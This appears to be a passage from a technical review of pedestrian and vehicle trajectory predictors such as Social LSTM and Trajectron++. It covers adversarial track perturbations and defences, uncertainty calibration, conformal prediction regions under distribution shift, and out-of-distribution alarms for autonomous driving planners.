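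That is evidence of some social understanding, but it comes from one scene and is weaker for Social LSTM than for other models. In a plot of several models' forecasts for the same input, the forecasts from Social Attention and directional pooling changed to avoid a collision, while Social LSTM's didn't.

The researchers also constructed encounters in which two pedestrians' paths would cross at a chosen future step. They ran each encounter 1,000 times with a little random noise. Both Social LSTM and directional pooling often predicted collisions. The collision rates didn't fall steadily for later encounters, even though these leave more time to react. In a plotted example, the social force model slowed one pedestrian down early enough to avoid the other, but Social LSTM didn't.

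In another example, shifting one person's track made the model predict a collision between two other people. Pooling carries the effect of the shift to the networks for those two people.

### Smoothing the track and training on attacks

Smoothing the observed track before giving it to the model should remove some of the unnatural shifts. Saadatnejad and colleagues fitted a fourth-order polynomial to each track, which lowered directional pooling's collision rate under attack from 88.0% to 61.6%. When they made the search account for the smoothing, the rate rose to 72.0%.

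A polynomial of this kind is flexible enough to follow a sudden bend at the end of a track. If it is a least-squares fit to nine evenly spaced positions, shifting the last position moves its smoothed value by 96% of the shift. A straight-line fit would reduce this to 38%, but it would also flatten real turns. The researchers don't report how smoothing affected accuracy on unchanged tracks.

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data. Saadatnejad and colleagues continued training the directional-pooling model on a mix of original and attacked tracks and compared this with adding random noise.

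| Further training | ADE / FDE (m) | Collisions, original | Collisions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 / 1.23 | 7.3% | 37.3% |
| Random noise | 0.57 / 1.23 | 7.5% | 36.1% |
| Attacked tracks | 0.60 / 1.28 | 6.5% | 14.7% |

Training on attacked tracks cut the collision rate under attack by 60% and slightly lowered it on the original tracks, but the ADE rose by 5% and the FDE by 4%. Training with random noise instead barely helped. It worked much better against real tracking errors in the study by Da Silva Martins and colleagues, but those errors aren't chosen to cause a collision.

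Without further training, the model has an attacked collision rate of 37.3% in the training experiment and 88.0% in the main test, although its original rate is 7.3% in both. The training experiment limited shifts to 0.03 metres, while the main test allowed up to 0.2 metres. The average shift in the main test was 0.042 metres, so many of those changes would have exceeded the tighter limit. The retrained model's rate of 14.7% is therefore comparable with 37.3%, not 88.0%, and the experiment doesn't show how well that model would resist shifts of 0.2 metres.

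### Attacks on vehicle predictors

For vehicles, the usual concern is a driver who deliberately follows a misleading path near a self-driving car. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tested three predictors on three datasets. The attacks shifted a vehicle's recorded positions by up to 1 metre and kept its speed, acceleration and change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. They raised the ADE by 167% on average. In 62% of attacks, the forecast's average deviation was more than half a lane width.

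One of the three models, FQA, reads positions with an LSTM and is the closest to Social LSTM. Its forecasts depend mainly on the last two positions, which makes those positions sensitive but leaves fewer others to attack. Shifting older positions had little effect on FQA, whereas shifting any position could affect Trajectron++. On the NGSIM highways, the attack raised FQA's ADE from 5.44 to 7.05 metres and that of Trajectron++, which uses more information about the vehicle's motion, from 2.31 to 9.64 metres.

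A real car also makes a new forecast several times a second, so an attacker has to mislead a series of forecasts with one continuous path. On Apolloscape, a dataset of city traffic, the attack raised the ADE by 239% when it targeted a single forecast and by 142% when it targeted every forecast over three seconds. The share of deviations larger than half a lane fell from 54% to 22%.

*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* points out that ADE and FDE don't measure how an attack affects the autonomous car. Zhang, Hu and colleagues so examined how one attack affected the car's planner. Shifts of up to 0.5 metres made a car driving straight appear to be changing lanes, and the planner braked at 12 metres per second squared, hard enough to risk a rear-end collision.

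Their defences also reduced accuracy on normal inputs. Smoothing all tracks only at test time lowered the error under attack by 13% but raised the normal error by 28%. Smoothing during training as well, combined with randomly altered training tracks, lowered the error under attack by 26% and raised the normal error by 11%. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a better trade-off from adversarial training with extra data augmentation, which improved performance under attack by 46% and reduced it on clean data by 3%.

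### Changes that a car could drive

Limiting how far each position moves doesn't guarantee that a vehicle could follow the new path. Moving one position in the middle of a steady track by 0.2 metres changes the acceleration there by

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2}{\Delta t^2},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. With the 0.4-second steps of the pedestrian data, this is 2.5 metres per second squared, which a walker can manage for a moment. With steps of 0.1 seconds, it is 40, about four times the acceleration of gravity.

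*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of how vehicles move to keep the altered paths physically possible. The attack still raised prediction errors by more than 50%, and in simulation it could make a self-driving car leave the road or hit another vehicle.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, measured how much this restriction matters. They attacked Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, with positions every 0.1 seconds and forecasts of 1.2 seconds. The table shows the attacks designed to raise the ADE.

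| Change | ADE (m) | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Largest shift (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.5 | – |
| Positions, limited only in distance | 4.05 | 53 | 0.77 |
| Positions, with limits based on the dataset | 3.07 | 49 | 0.71 |
| Acceleration and steering | 1.03 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Same, with the future path kept close to the original | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

The attack on acceleration and steering moved the car at least as far as the attacks on positions did, but caused a much smaller error. Most of the damage in the second and third rows therefore came from motion that no car could produce, which a simple filter could detect.

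The third row gives results for the method of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, but it doesn't show that their original paths were equally impossible. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator data include crashes with extreme accelerations, which loosened the limits.

The test in the last row addresses another problem. Suppose a driver who is about to turn left swerves so far to the right that she can no longer make the turn. A model that then predicts she won't turn is correct, but its error is large when measured against the recorded left turn. Schumann and colleagues therefore allowed only changes after which the car could still continue close to its recorded path. The error still doubled, though part of the reduction from 1.03 to 0.25 metres must be due to the smaller shifts.

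They also searched for paths that end in a real collision while the forecast still looks safe. With drivable changes, 72% of the paths collided with the self-driving car, yet the ADE was about the same as on the original tracks. Some of these collisions may be impossible to predict, because the search could also change the car's course after the last observed position.

*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt each changed track as a smooth curve that a vehicle could steer along. The ADE rose by 120% on average, so drivable changes can cause large errors on real city traffic too.

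*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker doesn't need access to the model's internal calculations. With shifts below 0.45 metres, 41% to 81% of the attacks made a vehicle appear to be starting a different manoeuvre. The method keeps the changed track close to the original but sets no explicit limits on acceleration or steering, so some of the changed tracks might be impossible to drive.

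### Averaging forecasts over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing runs a predictor on several copies of a track, each with different random noise, and averages the forecasts, so a change that depends on exact positions has less effect. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested this with 20 copies on Trajectron++ and a newer model, ADAPT, using the simulated left turns (L-GAP) and recordings from German roundabouts (rounD). The table gives the ADE in metres for drivable attacks with a limit of 0.25 metres. For each model, it uses the smoothing setting that helped on both datasets without retraining.

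| Model and data | Original | Attacked | Original, smoothed | Attacked, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.12 | 4.99 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.17 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The same kind of attack multiplied the error by 43 in one row and by 1.2 in another, so a result for one model and dataset doesn't reliably predict the result for others. Smoothing always reduced the error under attack. Schumann and colleagues say it worsens predictions on the original data marginally at most, but it nearly tripled the error of Trajectron++ on the original roundabout data.

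A search can fail to find a harmful change that exists, whereas randomized smoothing can sometimes prove that none exists below a certain size. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, calculated such guarantees for four pedestrian predictors, though not for Social LSTM. They added noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ up to 10,000 times and counted how often the forecast stayed within a chosen error. If $p$ is a cautious estimate of that share, the guarantee covers every change up to the size

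$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.4$ metres and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is 0.93 metres. This is the combined size of all the shifts, so if they are spread evenly over one person's eight positions, each can be 0.33 metres.

The error limit was generous on ETH and UCY, where a forecast counted as safe if the best of 20 paths had an ADE of at most 2 metres. A path at that limit ends 3.7 metres from the true endpoint if its error grows steadily, which could put a pedestrian on the road instead of the pavement. A stricter test on one person in the Hotel scene required all the predicted paths to stay within the 2-metre limit, and two of the four models received no guarantee. Adding more noise extends the guarantee but makes some models less accurate. MemoNet's best-of-20 ADE rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres at the highest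 noise level.

This calculation needs the person's true future path, so it can certify recorded scenes but not a forecast in live traffic. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) describes a method that instead calculates bounds on the forecast itself. These bounds limit how far an attacker can move the forecast, but they don't guarantee that it was accurate before the attack.

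## Whether the stated uncertainty stays right under shift

A robot that plans a path around a pedestrian uses the predicted spread to decide how much room to leave. If the model gives her position a standard deviation of 0.3 metres along each axis, the circle that should contain her 90% of the time has a radius of 0.64 metres. If the robot moves to a new scene where the errors are twice as large but the model's stated spread stays the same, that circle contains her only 44% of the time.

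### What the training loss leaves open

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) training fits the predicted spread only to errors on the training data, so the spread may be wrong in a new place even when the training loss is low.

Suppose the stated deviations are 0.3 metres, but the true position is 1.2 metres from the mean along one axis. The loss for that position is

$$\log(2\pi\times 0.3^2)+\frac{1.2^2}{2\times 0.3^2} = -0.57+8.00 = 7.43.$$

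For an error of this size, the best pair of equal deviations is $1.2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.85 metres, which gives

$$\log(2\pi\times 0.85^2)+\frac{1.2^2}{2\times 0.85^2} = 1.51+1.00 = 2.51.$$

The mean is equally wrong in both cases, so overconfidence accounts for the difference of 4.92. Under the narrow forecast, an error of at least 1.2 metres has a probability of about 1 in 3,000, which a planner may treat as negligible. Under the wide forecast, the probability is 37%.

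The training loss does not push the model toward the wide forecast if such errors are rare in the training scenes. When the errors in those scenes have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per axis, the average loss is 0.43 with the narrow forecast and 1.64 with the wide one.

The spread that Social LSTM predicts can also be too small in a familiar scene, because a network usually fits its training tracks more closely than new tracks from the same place, and each Gaussian describes the uncertainty in only one step of a rollout.

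### Noise in behaviour and ignorance of a place

A pedestrian at a fork may turn left or right, and no amount of data from that fork is enough to determine which way the next person will go. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as how people walk on a square missing from its training data, and recordings from that square would reduce it.

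A single Gaussian output represents only the uncertainty that arises when similar inputs lead to different paths. During training, the spread grows where those paths vary more. The network still returns a standard deviation for an unfamiliar input, but training never linked that number to unfamiliarity, so it may be large or small by accident.

An ensemble gives an estimate of both. It consists of several networks that differ in their random starting weights, and its total variance along one axis is

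$$\sigma^2_{total} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar{\mu})^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of networks and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of their means $\mu_m$. The first term is the average noise that the networks state, and the second is their disagreement. Suppose five networks each state a deviation of 0.3 metres. If their means agree, the total is also 0.3 metres. If their means are at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 metres, the disagreement adds 0.32 square metres and the total deviation is 0.64 metres.

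Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less compute. It runs one network many times, switching off a random part each time, and uses the variation between runs as a measure of ignorance. Both methods also have an advantage in best-of-K scores because they produce extra candidate paths, 30 each in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction* (2025).

Leaving out uncertainty about the model itself can also make the mean prediction less accurate. *Long-Term On-Board Prediction of People in Traffic Scenes under Uncertainty* (2017) compared an LSTM that models only noise in the data with a Bayesian LSTM that models both kinds of uncertainty. The Bayesian version had a 16% to 18% lower squared error and a better likelihood score. The paper attributes the difference to the noise term compensating for the missing model uncertainty, which reduces accuracy.

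If all five networks in an ensemble trained on scenes where people walk horizontally, they may all underpredict vertical movement by the same amount on a new map. Their predictions would then agree despite being wrong, so the spread between them would not reveal the error.

### Calibration tests on ETH and UCY

In *Uncertainty estimation of pedestrian future trajectory using Bayesian approximation* (2022), Nayak, Eskandarian and Doerzaph applied dropout to an LSTM that had no pooling. They trained it on squared error, so the spread came only from dropout. For forecasts of 3.2 seconds, about 90% of the true x coordinates were within two standard deviations of the mean, compared with 95% for a correct Gaussian. The share was lower along y, where people moved less, and it fell for longer forecasts.

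The training and test cases came from the same recordings, so the study doesn't cover new places. The width of the spread also depends on the share of weights dropped. In a plotted example from another of the study's networks, raising that share from 20% to 40% widened the spread considerably along x. Tuning the coverage on one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be right on the next.

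Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, trained Social LSTM itself with NLL on 70% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They counted how many true positions fell inside the predicted regions of one, two and three standard deviations. The table shows their results converted to percentages.

| Test data | Within 1σ | Within 2σ | Within 3σ |
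|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Gaussian | 39 | 86 | 99 |
| Social LSTM, ETH | 43 | 67 | 82 |
| Social LSTM, Hotel | 50 | 72 | 84 |
| Social LSTM, Zara | 67 | 88 | 95 |
| Social LSTM, Univ | 55 | 88 | 97 |
| Social LSTM, average | 54 | 78 | 89 |
| Plain LSTM, average | 48 | 77 | 89 |

On average, 11% of the true positions fell outside the region that should contain 99% of them, even though the model had trained on the same scenes. Pooling made little difference. The inner region, by contrast, contained too many positions in all four datasets. The paper's figures therefore show that the NLL version was underconfident in the inner region, although the paper describes it as overconfident at both one and two standard deviations.

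A mixture of easy and hard cases could produce this pattern. Suppose 90% of people walk straight and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per axis, while 10% turn and have a deviation of 0.9 metres. If the network can't distinguish the two groups in advance, the best single deviation is 0.3 metres. The inner region then holds about 90% of positions instead of 39%, and the outer region holds 94% instead of 99%.

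Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues instead blame the loss, partly because they argue that it rewards the model for pushing the ratio of error to predicted spread towards zero. This overlooks the logarithm in the loss, which penalises widening the forecasts to shrink that ratio. When the loss is minimised on the training data, the squared error divided by the predicted variance averages one per axis, as it should. Limited data and the wrong shape of distribution are more convincing explanations.

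Their remedy is a loss that compares the whole distribution of these scaled errors with the one a correct Gaussian would produce. They measure miscalibration as the average gap between stated and observed coverage over 100 confidence levels. For Social LSTM, the new loss reduced this gap from 12.0 to 7.0 percentage points and the ADE from 0.95 to 0.77 metres. The comparison somewhat favours the new loss, because the researchers tuned the training settings for it but used the published settings for NLL.

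They ran a leave-one-scene-out test only on DSTIGCN, a newer graph network that also outputs Gaussians. The table gives its results with NLL training.

| Test data | Gap, trained on the same data (points) | Gap, trained on the other data (points) | ADE, same / other (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 15.7 | 27.4 | 1.14 / 0.93 |
| Hotel | 7.3 | 15.0 | 0.23 / 0.56 |
| Zara | 8.9 | 10.3 | 0.32 / 0.36 |
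| Univ | 11.1 | 25.5 | 0.53 / 0.62 |
| Average | 10.9 | 19.6 | 0.56 / 0.62 |

The average calibration gap nearly doubled, while the ADE rose by only 11%. On ETH, the model trained elsewhere was more accurate, probably because it had much more training data, but its calibration was much worse. Distance errors alone wouldn't have shown this. With the new loss, the gap still rose from 5.6 to 15.2 points. Social LSTM faces the same risk, but its gap in a held-out scene wasn't measured here.

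Better calibration doesn't always make a planner safer. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues placed a simulated robot in the recorded crowds and counted how often it reached its goal. With the plain LSTM, the new loss raised the success rate from 77% to 91% on ETH. With Social LSTM, it lowered the rate from 86% to 82% on ETH and from 95% to 91% on Hotel, raised it from 82% to 84% on Zara, and left it at 85% on Univ. The ETH test had only 44 scenarios, so Social LSTM's drop there is about two scenarios.

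### The vehicle data in Shifts

Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) built the *Shifts* dataset to test accuracy and uncertainty together on data from new conditions. Its vehicle part has 600,000 scenes from the self-driving cars of the Russian company Yandex, covering six places, three seasons and four kinds of weather. Each 10-second scene includes a detailed map, and the model observes the first five seconds and predicts the next five.

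The training scenes and the familiar test scenes were recorded in Moscow without rain or snow. The shifted development set comes from Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia and Modiin in Israel, and the shifted final evaluation set comes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Both shifted sets also include rain and snow, so the overall results can't separate the effect of a new city from that of bad weather.

Malinin and colleagues tested two predictors, both trained to maximise the likelihood of recorded paths. Behavioural cloning (BC) uses a simple recurrent network. The deep imitative model (DIM) uses an autoregressive flow, which transforms random noise step by step into a path and can represent several distinct futures. Neither uses social pooling. The table gives the results on the final evaluation set, with familiar scenes listed before shifted ones. The weighted ADE averages the errors of up to five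 predicted paths, weighting each by the model's confidence in it.

| Model | minADE (m) | Weighted ADE (m) | Corrected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, one network | 0.83 / 1.08 | 1.10 / 1.41 | 60.2 / 98.8 |
| BC, five networks | 0.78 / 1.01 | 1.03 / 1.30 | 57.8 / 95.0 |
| DIM, one network | 0.76 / 0.94 | 1.55 / 1.88 | 50.5 / 76.0 |
| DIM, five networks | 0.73 / 0.92 | 1.42 / 1.75 | 51.2 / 78.9 |

The minADE was 24% to 31% higher in the shifted scenes. Combining five BC networks reduced it by about 6% in both kinds of scene, so the ensemble lost almost as much accuracy under shift as a single network did. For DIM, the ensemble slightly worsened the likelihood score, a version of NLL adapted to several possible futures.

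To test the uncertainty estimates, Malinin and colleagues ranked the forecasts from most to least uncertain, replaced them with the true paths in that order, and averaged the error over the whole process. With a random ranking, this average would be half the original error. A good ranking gives a lower value because it replaces the worst forecasts first.

The next table compares the two values for the weighted ADE, using all evaluation scenes. The last column gives the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a random shifted scene receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one (random guessing would score 50%).

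| Model | Measured average (m) | With a random ranking (m) | Shifted scene ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC, one network | 0.29 | 0.58 | 52.8% |
| BC, five networks | 0.26 | 0.54 | 52.1% |
| DIM, one network | 0.46 | 0.81 | 51.8% |
| DIM, five networks | 0.41 | 0.75 | 50.9% |

The uncertainty scores identified bad predictions well but were nearly useless for detecting a new city or bad weather. Malinin and colleagues suggest that traffic may be inherently uncertain everywhere. A busy junction in Moscow could then score higher than an empty street in Tel Aviv. The choice of score might also matter. In the dataset's weather-forecasting part, measures of disagreement between models scored 78% to 80% at detecting shifted data, against 66% for total uncertainty, which was better at finding errors.

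These tests check only the order of the uncertainties. If a model's predicted spread were one tenth of the correct value for every forecast, the ranking and the scores would stay the same, but the planner would leave far too little room.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the size of a region from errors measured on separate recordings, called calibration data. It works with any predictor and doesn't assume that the errors follow a Gaussian. With $k$ past errors and an accepted failure probability $\delta$, it sorts the errors and takes number

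$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose a program has 19 past errors for forecasts 4.8 seconds ahead, and the three largest are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6 metres. For a 90% region, $p$ is 18, and the 18th smallest error is 1.1 metres, so the program draws a circle of that radius around each new predicted position. If the new error comes from the same distribution as the old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The true position falls inside the circle if the new error is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

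*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) used this method with Social LSTM. The planner repeatedly computes a path that stays outside the circles around all pedestrians' predicted positions. To bound the probability that any pedestrian leaves their circle during $T$ steps, the method divides the allowed failure probability by $T$. If the total allowed is 5% over 20 steps, each step may fail in only 0.25% of cases, so with 2,000 calibration trajectories the radius at each step is the fifth-largest error.

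In the first test, simulated pedestrians walked in groups of three. All the regions contained the true positions in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, compared with the guaranteed 95%. This suggests the circles were larger than necessary, because dividing the probability by the number of steps is a cautious rule.

The second test used a crossing with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car violated the safety distance in one of 100 runs. But the formal guarantee doesn't fully cover this test. Lindemann and colleagues calculated the regions for only 15 seconds of a 30-second run, used the smallest radius where several were available, and let the planner violate the safety distance, with a penalty, when it found no other solution.

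In both tests, the calibration data came from the same simulation as the test data. The method also assumes that the robot's movements don't change how pedestrians walk, an assumption that fails if someone steps aside for the robot.

### When the calibration data no longer match

The 90% guarantee is an average over everyone whose path is predicted. If nine people in ten walk straight and the circles contain 95% of them, the guarantee is met even if the circles contain only 45% of those who turn. Coverage then falls below 90% in places where a larger share of people turn.

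*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measured this effect for the constant velocity model on nuScenes. When calibrated on straight driving with a 90% coverage target, the regions covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles. Moving from Boston to Singapore made little difference, with a 90th-percentile error of 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. The constant velocity model hasn't learned anything about Boston that could be wrong in Singapore, but a trained network might have, so this result is weak evidence that Social LSTM's regions would keep their coverage in a new city.

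*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its prediction regions averaged 90.9% coverage on held-out scenes of ETH and UCY, against a target of 90%, and presents this as robustness to shift. However, it calibrated the regions on half of the test cases from each held-out scene, so the result doesn't show that coverage would hold in a place with no calibration data. The paper also states that its guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the errors carries no information, and not identical distributions. But exchangeable errors do have identical distributions, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a new place, where the errors may be distributed differently.

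A second test in the same paper used a real shift, calibrating on vehicles slower than 5 metres per second and testing on faster ones. Coverage didn't fall below the target. A shift therefore lowers coverage only if it makes errors larger relative to the regions.

Local calibration is a practical remedy where a camera can first record enough trajectories. Under Lindemann and colleagues' rule for 20 steps and a 5% failure probability, the radius is infinite with fewer than 399 trajectories, and the whole Hotel recording contains only 390 people.

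### Adaptive and shift-robust regions

Adaptive conformal prediction resizes the regions during use, enlarging them after a miss and shrinking them slightly after a hit. In a common version with a 90% target and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the accepted failure probability by 4.5 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.5, so the changes cancel out at nine hits per miss. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) puts such regions around LSTM forecasts and uses them to shield a planner from unsafe actions.

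*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the adaptive guarantee applies only to average coverage over time. A predictor that misses the first 100 positions in a new place and hits the next 900 has 90% coverage, but a collision could happen during the first 100.

Shift-robust methods enlarge the regions in advance. If no error in the new place is more than 0.5 metres larger than its counterpart in the calibration data, adding 0.5 metres to the radius preserves the guarantee, so the 1.1-metre circle from the earlier example becomes a 1.6-metre circle. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) assumes a limit on the size of the shift and uses a similar allowance to monitor systems such as a robot arm.

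That limit is hard to know before the car enters the new place. Rahaman and colleagues estimate it from something the car can observe, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce typical prediction errors for each value of that quantity, calibrate the regions on these synthetic errors, and add a margin for the generative model's inaccuracy.

The test used a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles and ten environments, five of which supplied training data for the generative model. Lindemann and colleagues' original method, calibrated on one fixed environment, led to frequent safety violations when the car planned its whole path at the start. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions, even where coverage had dropped. The robust versions kept both coverage and safety at or above the 90% target throughout.

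However, the shifts were mild. The simulated obstacles moved slightly faster and headed for goals further to the side, and four of the five new environments lay between two that had supplied training data. An unfamiliar junction may not fall between training environments in this way. Rahaman and colleagues also call the method fast enough for real-time use because a planning step takes less than 0.5 seconds, but the simulation advanced in steps of 0.125 seconds.

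### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

Another approach is to raise an alarm when the predictor enters unfamiliar conditions. In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) monitor the prediction errors for a change point, the moment when the distribution of errors shifts. This can catch scenes that look ordinary to a person but that the model predicts poorly.

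CUSUM, a standard method for this task, keeps a running sum of each error minus a reference value and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. Suppose errors are usually about 0.5 metres, the reference value is 0.8 metres and the alarm goes off when the sum reaches 2 metres. If the errors jump to 1.3 metres, each adds 0.5 metres and the fourth triggers the alarm. A single bad forecast with an error of 1.8 metres adds only 1 metre, which the next few good forecasts cancel.

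Raising the alarm threshold to 4 metres would prevent more false alarms but delay detection to the eighth error. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) measure this trade-off by the worst-case average delay and the mean time between false alarms. The second measure is more intuitive for a driver. At ten checks per second, one false alarm in 1,000 checks means one every 100 seconds.

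These detectors also need the true positions before they can measure an error. A detector that uses the final error of a 4.8-second forecast can't flag a bad forecast until 4.8 seconds after the model made it. One-step-ahead errors are available sooner, but they may look normal until the pedestrian or car reaches an unfamiliar bend.

A detector that uses disagreement within an ensemble can react before the error occurs. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) tested one on Trajectron++ with nuScenes data and trajectories that represented attempted insurance fraud. The detector flagged 211 of 230 fraud trajectories, a miss rate of 8.3%, and wrongly flagged 869 of 6,230 ordinary ones, or 13.9%. The threshold was set for an error rate of about 4% per data point, but a single point above it flagged the whole trajectory.

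Such an alarm is less useful when dangerous cases are rarer. About one alarm in five was correct in this test. If one trajectory in 1,000 were fraudulent, 10,000 trajectories would produce about nine correct alarms and 1,389 false ones. The test also concerns unusual behaviour by one driver, so its error rates needn't apply to a new road layout. In Shifts, where the places and the weather changed, the uncertainty scores barely distinguished new scenes from familiar ones.

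### What a planner can do after an alarm

Because there are so many false alarms, the response has to be something the planner can repeat often without much disruption. In most traffic, it can slow down and keep more distance. It could also switch for a while to the constant velocity model, which learns nothing from the training scenes, although that model would predict a straight path even where the road bends.

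Guo and colleagues propose returning control to the human driver, and Malinin and colleagues mention a remote operator. Both take time, and if detection and handover together take five seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres. The car therefore has to slow down before the person takes over.

Enlarging the prediction regions keeps the car in control only while it can still find a path between them. In the CARLA test by Lindemann and colleagues, the car could not plan the whole run at the start because the constraints left no feasible path. A robot in a dense crowd can freeze for the same reason, and a car that stops in moving traffic creates a new danger for the vehicles behind it.
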